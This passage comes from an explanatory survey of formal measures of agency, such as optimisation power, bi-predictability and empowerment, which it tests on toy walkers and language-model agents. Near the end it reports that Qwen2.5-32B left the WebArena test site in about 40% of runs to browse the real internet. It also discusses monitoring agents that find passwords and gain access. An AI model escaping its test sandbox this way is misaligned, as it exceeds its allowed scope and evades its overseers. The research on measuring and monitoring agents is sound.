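The only choice left is the unit, k. It could, for example, be 1 divided by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale. This is strictly an impossibility result only if no choice of k is interesting. The proof doesn't quite rule out a good choice, because k may depend on the default distribution and the utilities in complicated ways.

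Yudkowsky's measure breaks the first, fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up linearity. His measure starts with disturbance, the amount by which an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, for better or worse. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that minimum doesn't raise the score. If expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore what the action lost.

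The published version measures disturbance by the divergence D(p‖p′) = Σ p log₂(p/p′), where p is the default distribution and p′ is the new one. This satisfies the first five requirements, but it is infinite whenever p′ gives zero probability to an outcome that was possible by default. A robot that never fails to tidy the room would therefore have an infinite score. Swapping p and p′ would bring the score back to 11 bits.

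The fifth requirement is also debatable. A person who wants money might take a menial job, or might rob someone at gunpoint, escape, and end up with less than the job would have paid. The robbery is harder to pull off, so perhaps it should score higher on a measure of how much someone can make happen, but it should not score higher on a measure of how well they serve their own goals.

### Choosing the default distribution

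Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the chance of having one by default is 1/4 in Berkeley and one in a million in the desert, getting one scores 2 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. That seems right, but estimating the two probabilities takes most of the knowledge of what is easy and hard that the measure was supposed to express.

A uniform default avoids the estimate, but its results depend on which outcomes are listed. If the tester adds a million outcomes in which the laws of physics break in different ways, and ranks them all at the bottom, any ordinary outcome gains many bits. A uniform default also doesn't reflect effort. If one button produces a taco and another produces the best of all possible worlds, pressing the second scores vastly more, although both take only one push.

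A default built from an observer's beliefs describes the world without the system, so learning more about that world can raise the score as well as lower it. The score rises, for example, when the owner of the room discovers that nobody else in the house ever tidies up. Some critics object that such a default makes optimisation a matter of ignorance, because someone who knew everything would never be surprised and so would count nothing as an optimiser. This is not quite right, since more knowledge doesn't always lower the score. Still, two observers with different beliefs will assign different scores unless they agree on an experiment that fixes the default.

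Deciding what to remove is a more serious difficulty. An observer who knows that a room contains a tidying robot will predict that the room will be tidy. To construct the default, the observer has to ignore the robot but keep everything else they know, which they can do only if they have already decided what counts as part of the robot. That decision is simple for a robot that someone can carry out of the room, but not for a tree or an economy. Optimisation power is therefore easier to use for testing a suspected agent than for finding one.

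The default may also include some intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks people take for granted the solutions that seem obvious to a human, including many that a chimpanzee would never find, and give credit only for what goes beyond them. He thinks this is why they say machines are still stupid. An AI system could thus have many bits of optimisation power compared with random noise but none compared with a competent person. A developer assessing a model would probably want both figures.

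### Inferring the ordering

The observer must fix the ranking in advance, as with a target set. Otherwise they could flip a coin 30 times, call the resulting sequence the goal, and credit the coin with 30 bits. *Defining optimization* compares this trick with the argument that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function.

Yudkowsky answers that assuming a goal must shorten the description of the evidence. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 coin flips as the goal takes about 30 bits, as many as the goal then saves, so the description gets no shorter. An observer who doesn't know a system's goal should use some of the evidence to infer the goal and some to infer the system's power. Together, the two should then predict the rest of the evidence well enough to save more bits than it takes to specify them. Even this is not sufficient, because there may be a simpler description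 without a goal. For example, a long run of heads can be described by saying that the coin always lands heads, without assuming that it has a goal.

Altair has developed this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. He begins with a coin that lands heads 20 times in a row. Suppose the prior probability is 0.999 that the coin is fair and 0.0001 that it always lands heads. A fair coin produces this sequence about once in a million attempts, so an observer who sees it should favour the trick coin by about 105 to 1. There are also about a million possible coins fixed to produce a particular irregular sequence, but each would have a minute prior probability. Priors that favour hypotheses with short programs automatically make the always-heads coin more probable than each of these. They also account for patterns that people would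 miss, such as flips that match the binary digits of π.

Altair applies the same reasoning to physical states. If a system reaches a state that a short program can describe, something other than chance probably brought it there. A fall in the state's complexity is therefore a sign of optimisation. He adds that a goal stored inside an optimiser must be fairly compressible, because the optimiser is only part of the world it steers.

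Dingle and Hutter (2026) argue in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* that, under certain conditions, the best and worst solutions to an optimisation problem are more likely to be simple. They also argue that coincidences among such solutions are more likely than a purely random model would suggest. If the same simple state is often the optimum for several problems, finding a system in that state doesn't show which problem it was solving.

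The corridor has this problem too, because a system that ends a run in cell 4 might want to go right, want the reward or want nothing. Simplicity is also a poor sign of agency in physical systems. An ice cube is less complex than the same amount of liquid water, so a freezing puddle would count as optimised. Agents can deliberately increase complexity too, as a card player does by shuffling a new deck.

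The method is also hard to run. No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so a tester has to use a compression program, which gives only an upper limit. The value also depends on the programming language. This effect matters little for a long string, but it would be much larger than the difference in complexity between two cells of a corridor.

### Algorithmic thermodynamics

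Kolmogorov complexity can also replace the observer's probabilities in the physics of optimisation. In 2025, Daniel C, who has worked on this approach with Aram Ebtekar, described three ways an agent can reduce the entropy of something else even though total entropy cannot fall. The agent can release waste heat into the surroundings, move the entropy into its own memory, or use information it already has about the thing it is changing.

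Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment from nineteenth-century physics, illustrates the second method. The demon controls a door in a partition between two halves of a box of gas. It lets particles through from left to right but not back, until all of them are on the right. As with the ball that settles in a valley, the information about where each particle began has to move elsewhere, in this case into the demon's memory.

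The third method works because two systems that share information have a joint entropy of H(A) + H(S) − I(A;S), where A is the agent and S is the thing it changes. If the agent erases the shared part from S, H(S) falls by I(A;S) and the shared information falls to zero, so the joint entropy stays the same. A demon that already knew where every particle was could therefore clear the left half without using more memory.

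Daniel C argues that the demon's capacity for such work depends on how much free memory it has, which cannot change merely because an outside observer changes their mind about the memory's contents. Ordinary entropy makes that confusion easy because it depends on a probability distribution, whereas algorithmic entropy is a property of the individual state. In the simplest case, it is the Kolmogorov complexity of a string that encodes the state, after the physicist has grouped microscopic states that differ only in fine detail. If the particles began in a regular pattern, the demon can compress its records and free some memory. If the records are already incompressible, it can free more memory only by destroying information, which releases entropy elsewhere.

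This removes one kind of dependence on the observer, though someone still has to choose the grouping, the encoding and the boundary of the agent. It also covers only a system's capacity to optimise, not the direction in which the system uses that capacity. Two demons with equal free memory have the same capacity, even if one gathers the gas on the left and the other on the right.

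## Unpredictable actions with predictable outcomes

Convergence and optimisation power measure only where a system ends up, not whether an observer could have predicted the steps it took to get there. The Kasparov example was striking because a weak player can predict the win but not the moves. Some measures of agency therefore require both that an observer cannot predict the system's next action and that the system's behaviour shows a pattern over time.

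The essay *Vingean agency* takes its name from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He can foresee her success but not her actions. He has little use for a separate model of her beliefs, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. If Bob later learns enough to calculate each of her moves, she no longer has Vingean agency from his perspective, although she hasn't changed. Similarly, ants have hardly any Vingean agency from the perspective of someone who understands how they find food in a kitchen. A test that relies on unpredictability must therefore specify the observer.

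### Apparent actions and apparent goals

Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, define actions relative to a passive observer with a memory. An apparent action occurs if the same sensor reading and memory state lead to different next readings at two different times. The observer could not have predicted the difference from anything it knew, so it suspects a hidden mechanism. The amount of apparent action is H(S′|S,M), the uncertainty about the next reading S′ given the current reading S and the memory M.

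Apparent goal-directedness is the number of bits that a compression program such as gzip saves by compressing the whole sequence of readings. Biehl and Polani reason that any direction in the behaviour leaves a pattern, and any pattern makes the sequence easier to compress.

The path of a ball in flight is very compressible because the equations of motion describe it. The ball shows no apparent action to an observer who remembers the previous reading, since two successive positions give its speed and direction, which fix the rest of the path. Without that memory, a ball thrown straight up would seem to act, because it passes the same height once while rising and once while falling. A Brownian particle, such as a pollen grain jostled by water molecules, shows much apparent action but very little pattern. A thief guessing the combination of a safe shows both apparent action, because each attempt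 starts from the same position and continues differently, and pattern, because the thief never tries a combination twice.

The thief's pattern is faint, though. If the safe has 1,000 combinations, knowing that the thief never repeats one shortens a record of the first 100 attempts by only about 7 bits out of nearly 1,000. Gzip would probably miss the pattern, because it looks for repeated strings, not their absence.

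According to Biehl and Polani, an adversary can fool the observer either by being predictable, which removes the apparent action, or by relying on luck, which removes the pattern. In practice an adversary could also use a pattern that the compressor can't find. For example, the thief could use a cipher to put all 1,000 combinations in an order that looks random.

In the corridor, the ball, the robot and the planner show no apparent action, because each cell always leads to the same next cell. The instructed walker seems to act if the observer considers only its current cell. An observer who also remembers the previous cell can tell which way the walker is going and predict every step after the first. Even with this memory, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about each step of the random walker.

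The requirement of a pattern is meant to exclude this kind of noise, but whether it does depends on the log. A log of the random walker's moves can't be compressed, but a log of its positions can, because a cell number takes 2.32 bits by itself and only 1 bit once the previous cell is known. So after the first step, the random walker is the only one of the five that can meet both conditions, and the planner meets them on neither log.

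### Agency as incompressible behaviour

A simpler view drops the requirement that outcomes be predictable and equates agency with being hard to describe. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, sets out a version in which nothing that follows a short formula is an agent. The Kolmogorov complexity of an agent's trajectory must also grow in proportion to time, so that the agent keeps creating a history nobody could have predicted.

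A fair coin meets this condition, because a record of n flips almost always has a complexity of about n bits. Even a clever planner can't meet it if its program is fixed and its world has no chance, because the whole trajectory can be reproduced by a program containing the planner, its world and the number of steps, whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Steady growth in complexity therefore shows that the trajectory has a source of randomness, but doesn't show that anything is making choices. In the corridor, the random walker adds 1 bit of complexity per step, while the planner adds almost nothing.

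Kapelko recognises a related paradox. An ideal optimiser always acts rationally, which makes it predictable, so on this view a perfect agent would not be an agent. Kapelko answers that an agent consists of its accumulated experience as well as its program, and an observer would need all of that experience to predict it. But a tape recorder left running in a busy street also accumulates an incompressible history. Kapelko's full definition would exclude the recorder because it also requires a drive to control the future, but then control identifies the agent, rather than incompressibility.

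Another fix is to count only the length of the rule that produces the behaviour and ignore the random details. The coin then scores almost nothing, but the score now measures how complicated a system is, so an astronomical clock with hundreds of gears could score higher than a simple planner.

### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, measure how well a system's state and action predict what follows, and how well what follows reveals the state and action. If S is the state before a step, A the action and S′ the state afterwards, bi-predictability is

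P = I(S,A;S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)].

The numerator is the information that the state and action together share with the next state. The denominator adds up the uncertainty in the three variables taken separately. Predictability can be lost in either direction:

- Forward uncertainty, H(S′|S,A), is how unsure an observer who knows the state and action remains about the next state.
- Backward uncertainty, H(S,A|S′), is how unsure an observer who knows the next state remains about the state and action that led to it.

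The asymmetry, ΔH, is the forward uncertainty minus the backward uncertainty.

P can never exceed 1/2, because the shared information is at most H(S′) and at most H(S) + H(A), and the smaller of two numbers is never more than half their sum. P reaches 1/2 only if both uncertainties are zero and the state and action share no information with each other.

Acting usually lowers P because it adds H(A) to the denominator. If the action depends on the state, the information they share appears twice in the denominator but only once in the numerator. If the action is random, the numerator can rise enough to compensate only if both the old state and the action can be recovered from the next state. That is impossible in a system whose states are no more varied after a step than before it. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) attributes the decrease to actions that respond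 to observations, but random actions also lower P.

For one step in the corridor, the scores are:

| Walker | Forward uncertainty (bits) | Backward uncertainty (bits) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, robot, planner | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Instructed walker, random walker | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |

Forward uncertainty is 0 for all five because the current cell and direction determine the next cell. A walker that always goes right can have reached cell 4 from cell 3 or cell 4, which leaves 1 bit of backward uncertainty in two-fifths of the runs, or 0.40 bits on average. For a walker that goes either way with equal probability, every cell has two equally likely previous cells, so backward uncertainty is 1 bit.

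The measure therefore can't distinguish the instructed walker from the random one unless the observer includes the instruction in the state, both before and after the step. The instructed walker's backward uncertainty then falls to 0.40 bits, the same as the robot's, while the random walker's stays at 1 bit.

Hafez and colleagues call a system an agent if it meets three conditions, rather than judging it by P alone. The first is choice, meaning the state doesn't fully determine the action (H(A|S) > 0). The second is effect, meaning the action carries information about the next state beyond what the current state gives (I(A;S′|S) > 0). The third is a nonzero ΔH. The random walker meets all three. The planner fails the first two because its state determines its action. A language model that picks its words partly at random would count as an agent, but it would no longer count if its user set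 it to always pick the most probable word.

The condition on ΔH adds little to the condition on choice. The definitions give ΔH = H(S′) − H(S,A). In a long, steady run, each step's S′ is the next step's S, so S and S′ have almost the same entropy and ΔH is about −H(A|S). Without actions, ΔH is about 0 for any steady system. The ball's ΔH in the corridor is −0.40 only because its runs start evenly spread and then bunch up against the wall.

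### Experiments with bi-predictability

Hafez and colleagues ran 600 simulations of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the motion can be chaotic. P averaged between 0.47 and 0.48, and ΔH was almost exactly 0. They then measured 21 controllers trained to make a simulated two-legged robot run, and found a P of 0.33 ± 0.02 and a ΔH of −0.56 ± 0.22 bits. In the follow-up, they also report a P of 0.275 ± 0.029 for conversations with language models. They conclude that P settles near 1/3 in systems with agency and stays near 1/2 in systems without it.

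The pendulum is not a very informative comparison because its log has 1,000 readings per second. A pendulum barely moves in a millisecond, so each reading predicts the next. The random walker would also score close to 1/2 if someone logged its position a thousand times per step and kept no separate record of its actions.

A value near 1/3 doesn't require agency either. In a steady system, P is 1/3 whenever the actions are as varied as the states and each state and action together determine what happens next. Too little data can also produce this value. The researchers calculated P over windows of 300 steps, and if no state or action occurred twice in a window, P would be exactly 1/3 even for random actions. The measured ΔH isn't 0, which rules out this extreme case but not a milder version of it. Hafez and colleagues leave it to future work to test how much their results depend on the window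 length and on how finely they divide up the readings. A controller that moves the same robot at random would be a better comparison than a pendulum.

The researchers also used these quantities to detect disturbances. They disturbed each controller in eight ways, for example by adding noise to its sensors or increasing gravity by 10%. An alarm went off if P, ΔH or either uncertainty moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average. It detected 89.3% of the 168 disturbances with a median delay of 42 windows, compared with 44.0% and 184 windows for an alarm based on the robot's reward. An alarm based on P alone detected 73.2%.

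However, the detection rate may be inflated by false alarms. The alarm monitors four quantities, any of which can trigger it by accident, and each run had about 700 overlapping windows after the disturbance began. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did no dedicated analysis of false alarms on fresh, undisturbed runs. Even an accurate detection rate would show only that something about the interaction changed, not that the controller is an agent.

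In another experiment, Hafez and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, converse with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini for 85 to 200 turns. The action was Llama's reply, and the next state was the other model's next prompt. Using only counts of words and word fragments, the method detected every contradiction, change of topic and non-sequitur that the researchers inserted. P correlated with the similarity in meaning between prompts and replies in 85% of the 34 test conditions, but with another model's quality ratings in only 44%. P seems to track how closely the two sides of a conversation fit together more than how good the replies are.

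For dialogue, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, instead measure the share of the remaining uncertainty about the next message that the action removes, or I(A;S′|S)/H(S′|S). In a subset of conversations, they replaced each message with one from another turn. This typically lowered the share by 87–92%, so the share depends on which message was actually sent. But the share for the model's messages differed clearly from shuffled data in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model. In the corridor, the random walker has a share of 1, the highest possible. The planner's share is undefined because its current cell leaves no uncertainty about the next one.

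### Memory and adaptation

Fresh noise carries no information from one moment to the next, which suggests another way to exclude it. *Autonomy* (2008) proposes measuring autonomy by the information that a system's state carries about its own next state, given the history of its environment. Suppose a walker's state is its direction of movement. The random walker scores 0 because each direction is independent of the last, while the instructed walker scores 1 bit because its direction persists. The measure distinguishes the two walkers even if the observer can't hear the instruction, but it credits the instructed walker with autonomy for following an order. If the observer hears the instruction and counts it as part of the environment, the instructed walker's score falls to 0.

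When a system and its environment influence each other, this measure can't show which of them caused the correlation. *Autonomy* therefore adds a causal version for systems whose structure the observer knows. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compared the two approaches on tiny artificial brains evolved to follow a path. The symbols for left and right turns kept the same meanings in the easiest task, but their meanings changed from trial to trial in two harder ones. Of the 150 evolved brains, 97 completed every training path, but their wiring differed widely.

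The score based on observation was near 0 in the easiest task and about 1 bit in the harder ones, and it varied very little among brains that had solved the same task. It therefore reflected what the task required and not how a particular brain worked. Albantakis then calculated a causal score by setting the brains to each of their possible states, including those they never reached during the task. This score varied substantially among brains that had solved the same task.

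Kagan and colleagues argue more generally that behaviour alone is not enough to detect agency. The best poker player, for example, may lose because of bad cards. They also see a circularity: if people infer agency only from behaviour, then behaviour becomes the standard for agency, and a good imitation counts as the real thing. Their three classes of system therefore depend on how a system turns an input I into an output R. Leaving out noise, the formulas are:

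1. Reactive: R(t) = α(t)I(t). The multiplier α may change over time, but not in response to the input.
2. With memory: R(t) = T[I(t)]. The fixed rule T can use an internal state that depends on past inputs.
3. Adaptive: R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)], with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)). The function G updates the rule after each output.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one device of each kind: a simple switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before) and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each device a regular wave and plotted its output against its input. The switch's points lay on fixed lines. The memristor traced a loop, because the same input gave different outputs depending on earlier inputs. The adaptive device traced a loop that drifted. They also fed the devices a wave of rising frequency and estimated how strongly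 each output responded to the input in successive four-second windows. This sensitivity was constant for the switch, settled to a constant for the memristor and kept changing for the adaptive device.

These are still tests of behaviour, although the experimenter controls the inputs. The boundary between memory and adaptation also depends on how one describes the system. The adaptive device changes its rule only because some of its internal variables change according to fixed equations, so one could equally call those variables memory. Kagan and colleagues class recurrent neural networks, which feed their earlier activity back into themselves, as adaptive. But after training, such a network usually has fixed weights, and only its internal state changes, as in the ordinary memristor. Language models are also hard to classify, because their weights normally stay fixed during a conversation,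 but their earlier replies become part of the input and affect their next reply.

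## Empowerment, or how far actions can determine future states

The planner scored poorly on the measures in the previous section because its actions are easy to predict. But its motors could take it anywhere in the corridor, whereas the ball can only roll right. Empowerment measures this difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as the most information that a system's actions can carry into a later reading of its sensors. They wanted a general motive for animals and robots with no particular task, and summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

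For n steps, the formula is

E = max over p(a) of I(A;S),

where A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading after the last one, and p(a) is a probability distribution over sequences. The maximum covers every possible distribution, and it makes no difference which one the system actually follows. The mouse on the ice, for example, has a one-step empowerment of 0.19 bits if it can sense its position, because a fair coin flip between left and right is the best distribution. This is also true of a mouse that always goes right, although its choices and its position then share no information.

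Engineers call this kind of maximum the capacity of a communication channel. A sender chooses a signal, noise may alter it, and a receiver sees the result. The capacity is the most information that can get through if the sender uses the signals in the best proportions. For empowerment, the sender is the system when it acts and the receiver is the same system n steps later. The channel is the set of probabilities p(s|a) of each sensor reading s after each action sequence a.

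These probabilities must describe what the actions cause. If someone takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, their actions share information with the later weather but do not affect it. The review *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) therefore requires the tester to set the actions experimentally or rule out common causes. A log of ordinary behaviour is not enough to estimate the probabilities, especially if the system never tries most of its options.

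### Calculating the maximum

If every sequence of actions has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the system can reach. If there is noise, the tester can use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Calculate how much the results of each sequence differ from the results of the whole mixture, using d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a)/p(s)].
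3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^d(a), and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of d(a) stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

Suppose the mouse can always go left but slips on half its attempts to go right. With equal probabilities, d is 0.42 bits for left and 0.21 for right, and the average is 0.31. The algorithm shifts probability toward left, the more reliable choice, and settles at 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. Both values of d are then 0.32 bits.

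The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length, so an agent with five actions has nearly ten million sequences of ten steps. Salge and colleagues describe one shortcut, in which the tester keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends them from where they end, and selects again.

In a continuous world, an agent that could choose and sense its position with unlimited precision would have infinite empowerment. The tester therefore has to assume some noise or divide the readings into bins. Bins can create false differences in empowerment. If the tester rounds positions to whole numbers, an agent that moves 0.2 at a time seems to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, because from 1.5 it can cross into another bin.

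A common alternative is to treat the sensor reading as a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise, and to limit the strength, or power, of the actions. With a single action and a single sensor, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the signal power and N is the noise power, so a ratio of 15 gives 2 bits. With many actions and sensors, the tester splits the system into independent channels and gives more power to those where actions have more effect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses this method as its starting point for groups of agents. The method is fast but accurate only where the world responds almost linearly to the actions.

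### The first experiments

Klyubin and colleagues began with an agent on an endless grid that could step in four directions or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it starts. Adding an immovable box blocked some routes and lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now reach about 220 different combinations of its own position and the box's. When the agent could push the box but not sense its position, empowerment was again 5.93 bits everywhere.

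They also calculated empowerment across a maze of 100 cells. Five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the worst dead ends to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) in the most open places. Cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so a calculation limited to ten steps gave some information about the overall layout.

Both experiments compare places rather than agents. They show that empowerment identifies positions with many options, which is what the researchers wanted from a motive, but they don't test whether it also identifies agents.

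### Predictable results without a predictable choice

Empowerment maximises the information H(S) − H(S|A), which is large only when a system has many possible futures and can reliably select among them. Kapelko describes these requirements as having many options and a predictable result for each action. The idea that agents make the future predictable shares the second requirement but not the first. A system scores higher on a convergence test if it ends up in few states, whereas its empowerment is higher if it can reach many. Causal path entropy is also higher when more futures are open, but it counts them whether or not the system's actions select among them.

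An agent's empowerment also depends on how predictable other agents are. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports simulations in which interacting with a hard-to-predict agent lowered empowerment. Maximising empowerment was therefore enough to make the simulated agents avoid collisions.

In the corridor, any walker with a motor can reach any of the five cells in four steps, wherever it starts. The first column of scores below gives four-step empowerment. The second gives the mutual information between each walker's actions and its final cell under its own policy, when the observer knows the starting cell and the reward stays on the right.

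| Walker | Empowerment (bits) | Information under its own policy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0 | 0 |
| Robot | 2.32 | 0 |
| Planner | 2.32 | 0 |
| Instructed walker | 2.32 | 1 |
| Random walker | 2.32 | 2.03 |

Empowerment is the first measure in this report that can distinguish the ball from the planner without a disturbance, a moved reward or a special default distribution, but it gives the random walker the same score as the planner.

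The ball's score of zero also depends on how many actions the tester decides it has. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency as having at least two feasible policies that lead to different futures outside the system. For a system whose state changes but which has only one action, it finds zero empowerment over one, two and three steps. This helps avoid mistaking motion for control. But if the tester counts the robot's program as part of its body, going right is the robot's only action, and it scores 0 like the ball.

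### Ability and use

Empowerment does not depend on what a system does with its options. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore treats it as a property of a body in its environment rather than of a particular controller. A radio-controlled car has the same empowerment whether a skilled driver or nobody is at the controls. A developer would learn little from a model's empowerment about whether it pursues goals, but the measure would help in judging how much the model could do if it had goals.

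Replacing the best distribution with the system's own policy gives what *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls on-policy empowerment, which can never exceed empowerment. It is shown in the second column of the table and is a worse test of agency than the measure in the first column. It ranks the random walker highest and ties the planner with the ball, because a planner with one goal always makes the same choice in the same place.

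*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) takes a more promising approach. To find what a trained agent can actually do, it measures the channel from a collection of policies to their outcomes. The policies are closed-loop, so each action can depend on what the agent has just observed. A mouse that notices it has slipped, for instance, can correct the mistake on its next move, which it couldn't do if its actions were fixed in advance. If a tester applied this measure to the corridor and counted only the policies that each walker adopts in some circumstances, the planner and the instructed walker would each score 1 bit, since each can go to either end. The robot and the random walker have only one policy each and would score 0. But the tester would have to discover these policies by moving the reward and changing the instruction.

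What a system can do may also differ from what it believes it can do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the environment works, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs. A prisoner who doesn't know that the cell door is unlocked has more objective than subjective empowerment. The paper reserves "true empowerment" for what the agent can actually do, and a prisoner who doesn't know the door is unlocked probably can't actually leave.

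An agent keeps its full empowerment while idle. A planner that has switched off its motors to wait still has 2.32 bits, provided it can switch them on again, so the measure distinguishes it from a stone. But if someone bolts the planner to the floor, every action has the same result and its empowerment is zero. This agrees with the view of MacDermott and colleagues that Mr Jones has no agency over the grass when his sprinkler is broken, but not with Block's view that a paralysed person keeps the capacity to act. A low score for an AI system in a sealed test environment is therefore no guide to its empowerment outside. To measure that, the tester has to use the actions and sensors that the system would have in deployment.

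### Horizon and sensors

The walkers with motors have 1 bit of empowerment over one step, 1.58 over two, 2 over three and 2.32 over four. Their empowerment then stops rising because they have no more cells to reach. A short horizon can leave out important features of the world, such as a pushable box six steps away from an agent that looks five steps ahead. A long horizon can hide differences between cells. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with enough time can reach all of them from anywhere, so every cell scores 6.64 bits.

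A sensor that records too much has a similar effect. If a walker's sensor stores its whole path, each of the 16 possible sequences of four moves gives a different reading, and the walker's empowerment rises from 2.32 to 4 bits. Each further step adds another bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories, which is at most the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions. If an agent can do and perceive everything, empowerment no longer distinguishes one situation from another, a general problem that Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

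In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv measured how much an agent's sensor affects its empowerment by using simulated evolution to design the sensor. The agent lived on a grid with a signal source at the centre, and its sensor indicated which of up to 20 sampling points had the strongest signal. At the source, the best design gave 4.32 bits of empowerment over four steps, the maximum for a 20-point sensor. At a point 20 cells across and 20 up from the source, the best design gave only 2.81 bits, although the agent could move just as freely. Sensors that evolved near the source registered roughly where the agent was, while those that evolved far away registered only the direction of the source.

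Empowerment scores for different systems are hard to compare because they depend on how many outcomes the tester has distinguished, regardless of how much those outcomes matter. A machine that can set 40 lamps in any pattern and see the result has 40 bits of empowerment in a single step, far more than a person has when choosing which of a thousand cities to visit.

In *Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) object that a designer has to choose which variables send and receive the information. They propose a measure based on Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, the rate at which a system produces new, distinguishable trajectories. Their score is this rate when the actions are fixed in advance, minus the rate when the actions respond to the system's state. For example, an upright pole on a cart soon falls one way or the other without feedback, but a good controller can keep it balanced.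 In simulations of a single pendulum, a pole on a cart and a chaotic double pendulum, they tested a controller that maximised this score.

This is closer to making trajectories predictable, because it measures how much feedback reduces unpredictability. But the formula assumes the best possible feedback, so it too measures what a controller could do. Every walker in the corridor would also score 0, because the corridor has no chaos to suppress. The tester still needs a model of how the system moves, so they still have to choose which variables describe its state.

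### Estimating empowerment for language models

A language model's possible actions and observations are texts, which are too numerous to list, so *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment from records of models at work. Its "effective empowerment" is the average information that an action carries about a later state, given the current one. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer states more likely. The measure uses the model's own policy instead of searching for the distribution of actions that maximises this information, so it corresponds to the second column of the corridor table.

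EELMA converts each text into a short list of numbers. Neural networks then learn to pick out the observation that followed from a set of observations taken from other runs. They do this once with only the current observation and once with the action as well. The estimate of empowerment is how much the action helps, averaged over the records. Two descriptions of the same state should receive similar numbers, so that a change of wording doesn't look like a change in the world.

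Song and colleagues first tried EELMA on a five-by-five grid with boxes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment by counting. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the counted values was 0.80 to 0.94. When they paraphrased the observations, the typical error on the grid was 0.05 bits for EELMA and 0.30 bits for counting. Without written reasoning, models did worse and had less effective empowerment, which fell from 0.19 bits to about 0.01 on a smaller grid.

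They then tested four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding a price. On three of the four kinds of site, estimated empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with a performance score that favours quick success. But across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. Simple measures of how varied the behaviour was correlated less well with performance, but with 16 points, a correlation of 0.39 could easily be chance. On the imitation of Reddit, o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini 5%, yet their estimated empowerment was about the same (0.39 and 0.42 bits).

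The failures have understandable causes. The researchers suspect that the difficult part of the shopping tasks was reasoning about prices, not reaching the right page. Qwen2.5-32B scored highly on the Reddit tasks partly because it left the test site in about 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, empowerment rose with model size in the airline tasks but fell with it in the retail tasks. Every model failed the retail tasks at least 93% of the time, and the smaller ones made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages. The random walker scored highly for the same reason, since varied actions with varied results look like control even if they achieve nothing.

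The estimate also depends on what the tester asks the models to do. A model that always chose the same action in the same state would score zero, however capable it was. A capable model scores well partly because the researchers' prompts give it many different goals, which make its actions vary. The theoretical argument linking the score to capability also assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states. The three OpenAI models completed at most 17% of the tasks on any site, so the results don't show whether the correlation holds for agents that usually succeed. Tests of goal-directedness that adjust for capability instead measure whether a model uses the abilities it has.

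The method may be more useful for finding important moments within a run. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from one site and left the password on another page. GPT-4o found the password and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing a valid password had an average estimated empowerment of 0.21 bits, compared with −0.15 for an invalid one. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure reflects error in the estimate. Still, the difference suggests that a monitor could detect when an agent gains access to something, even without a list of everything the agent should not access.

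### Plasticity

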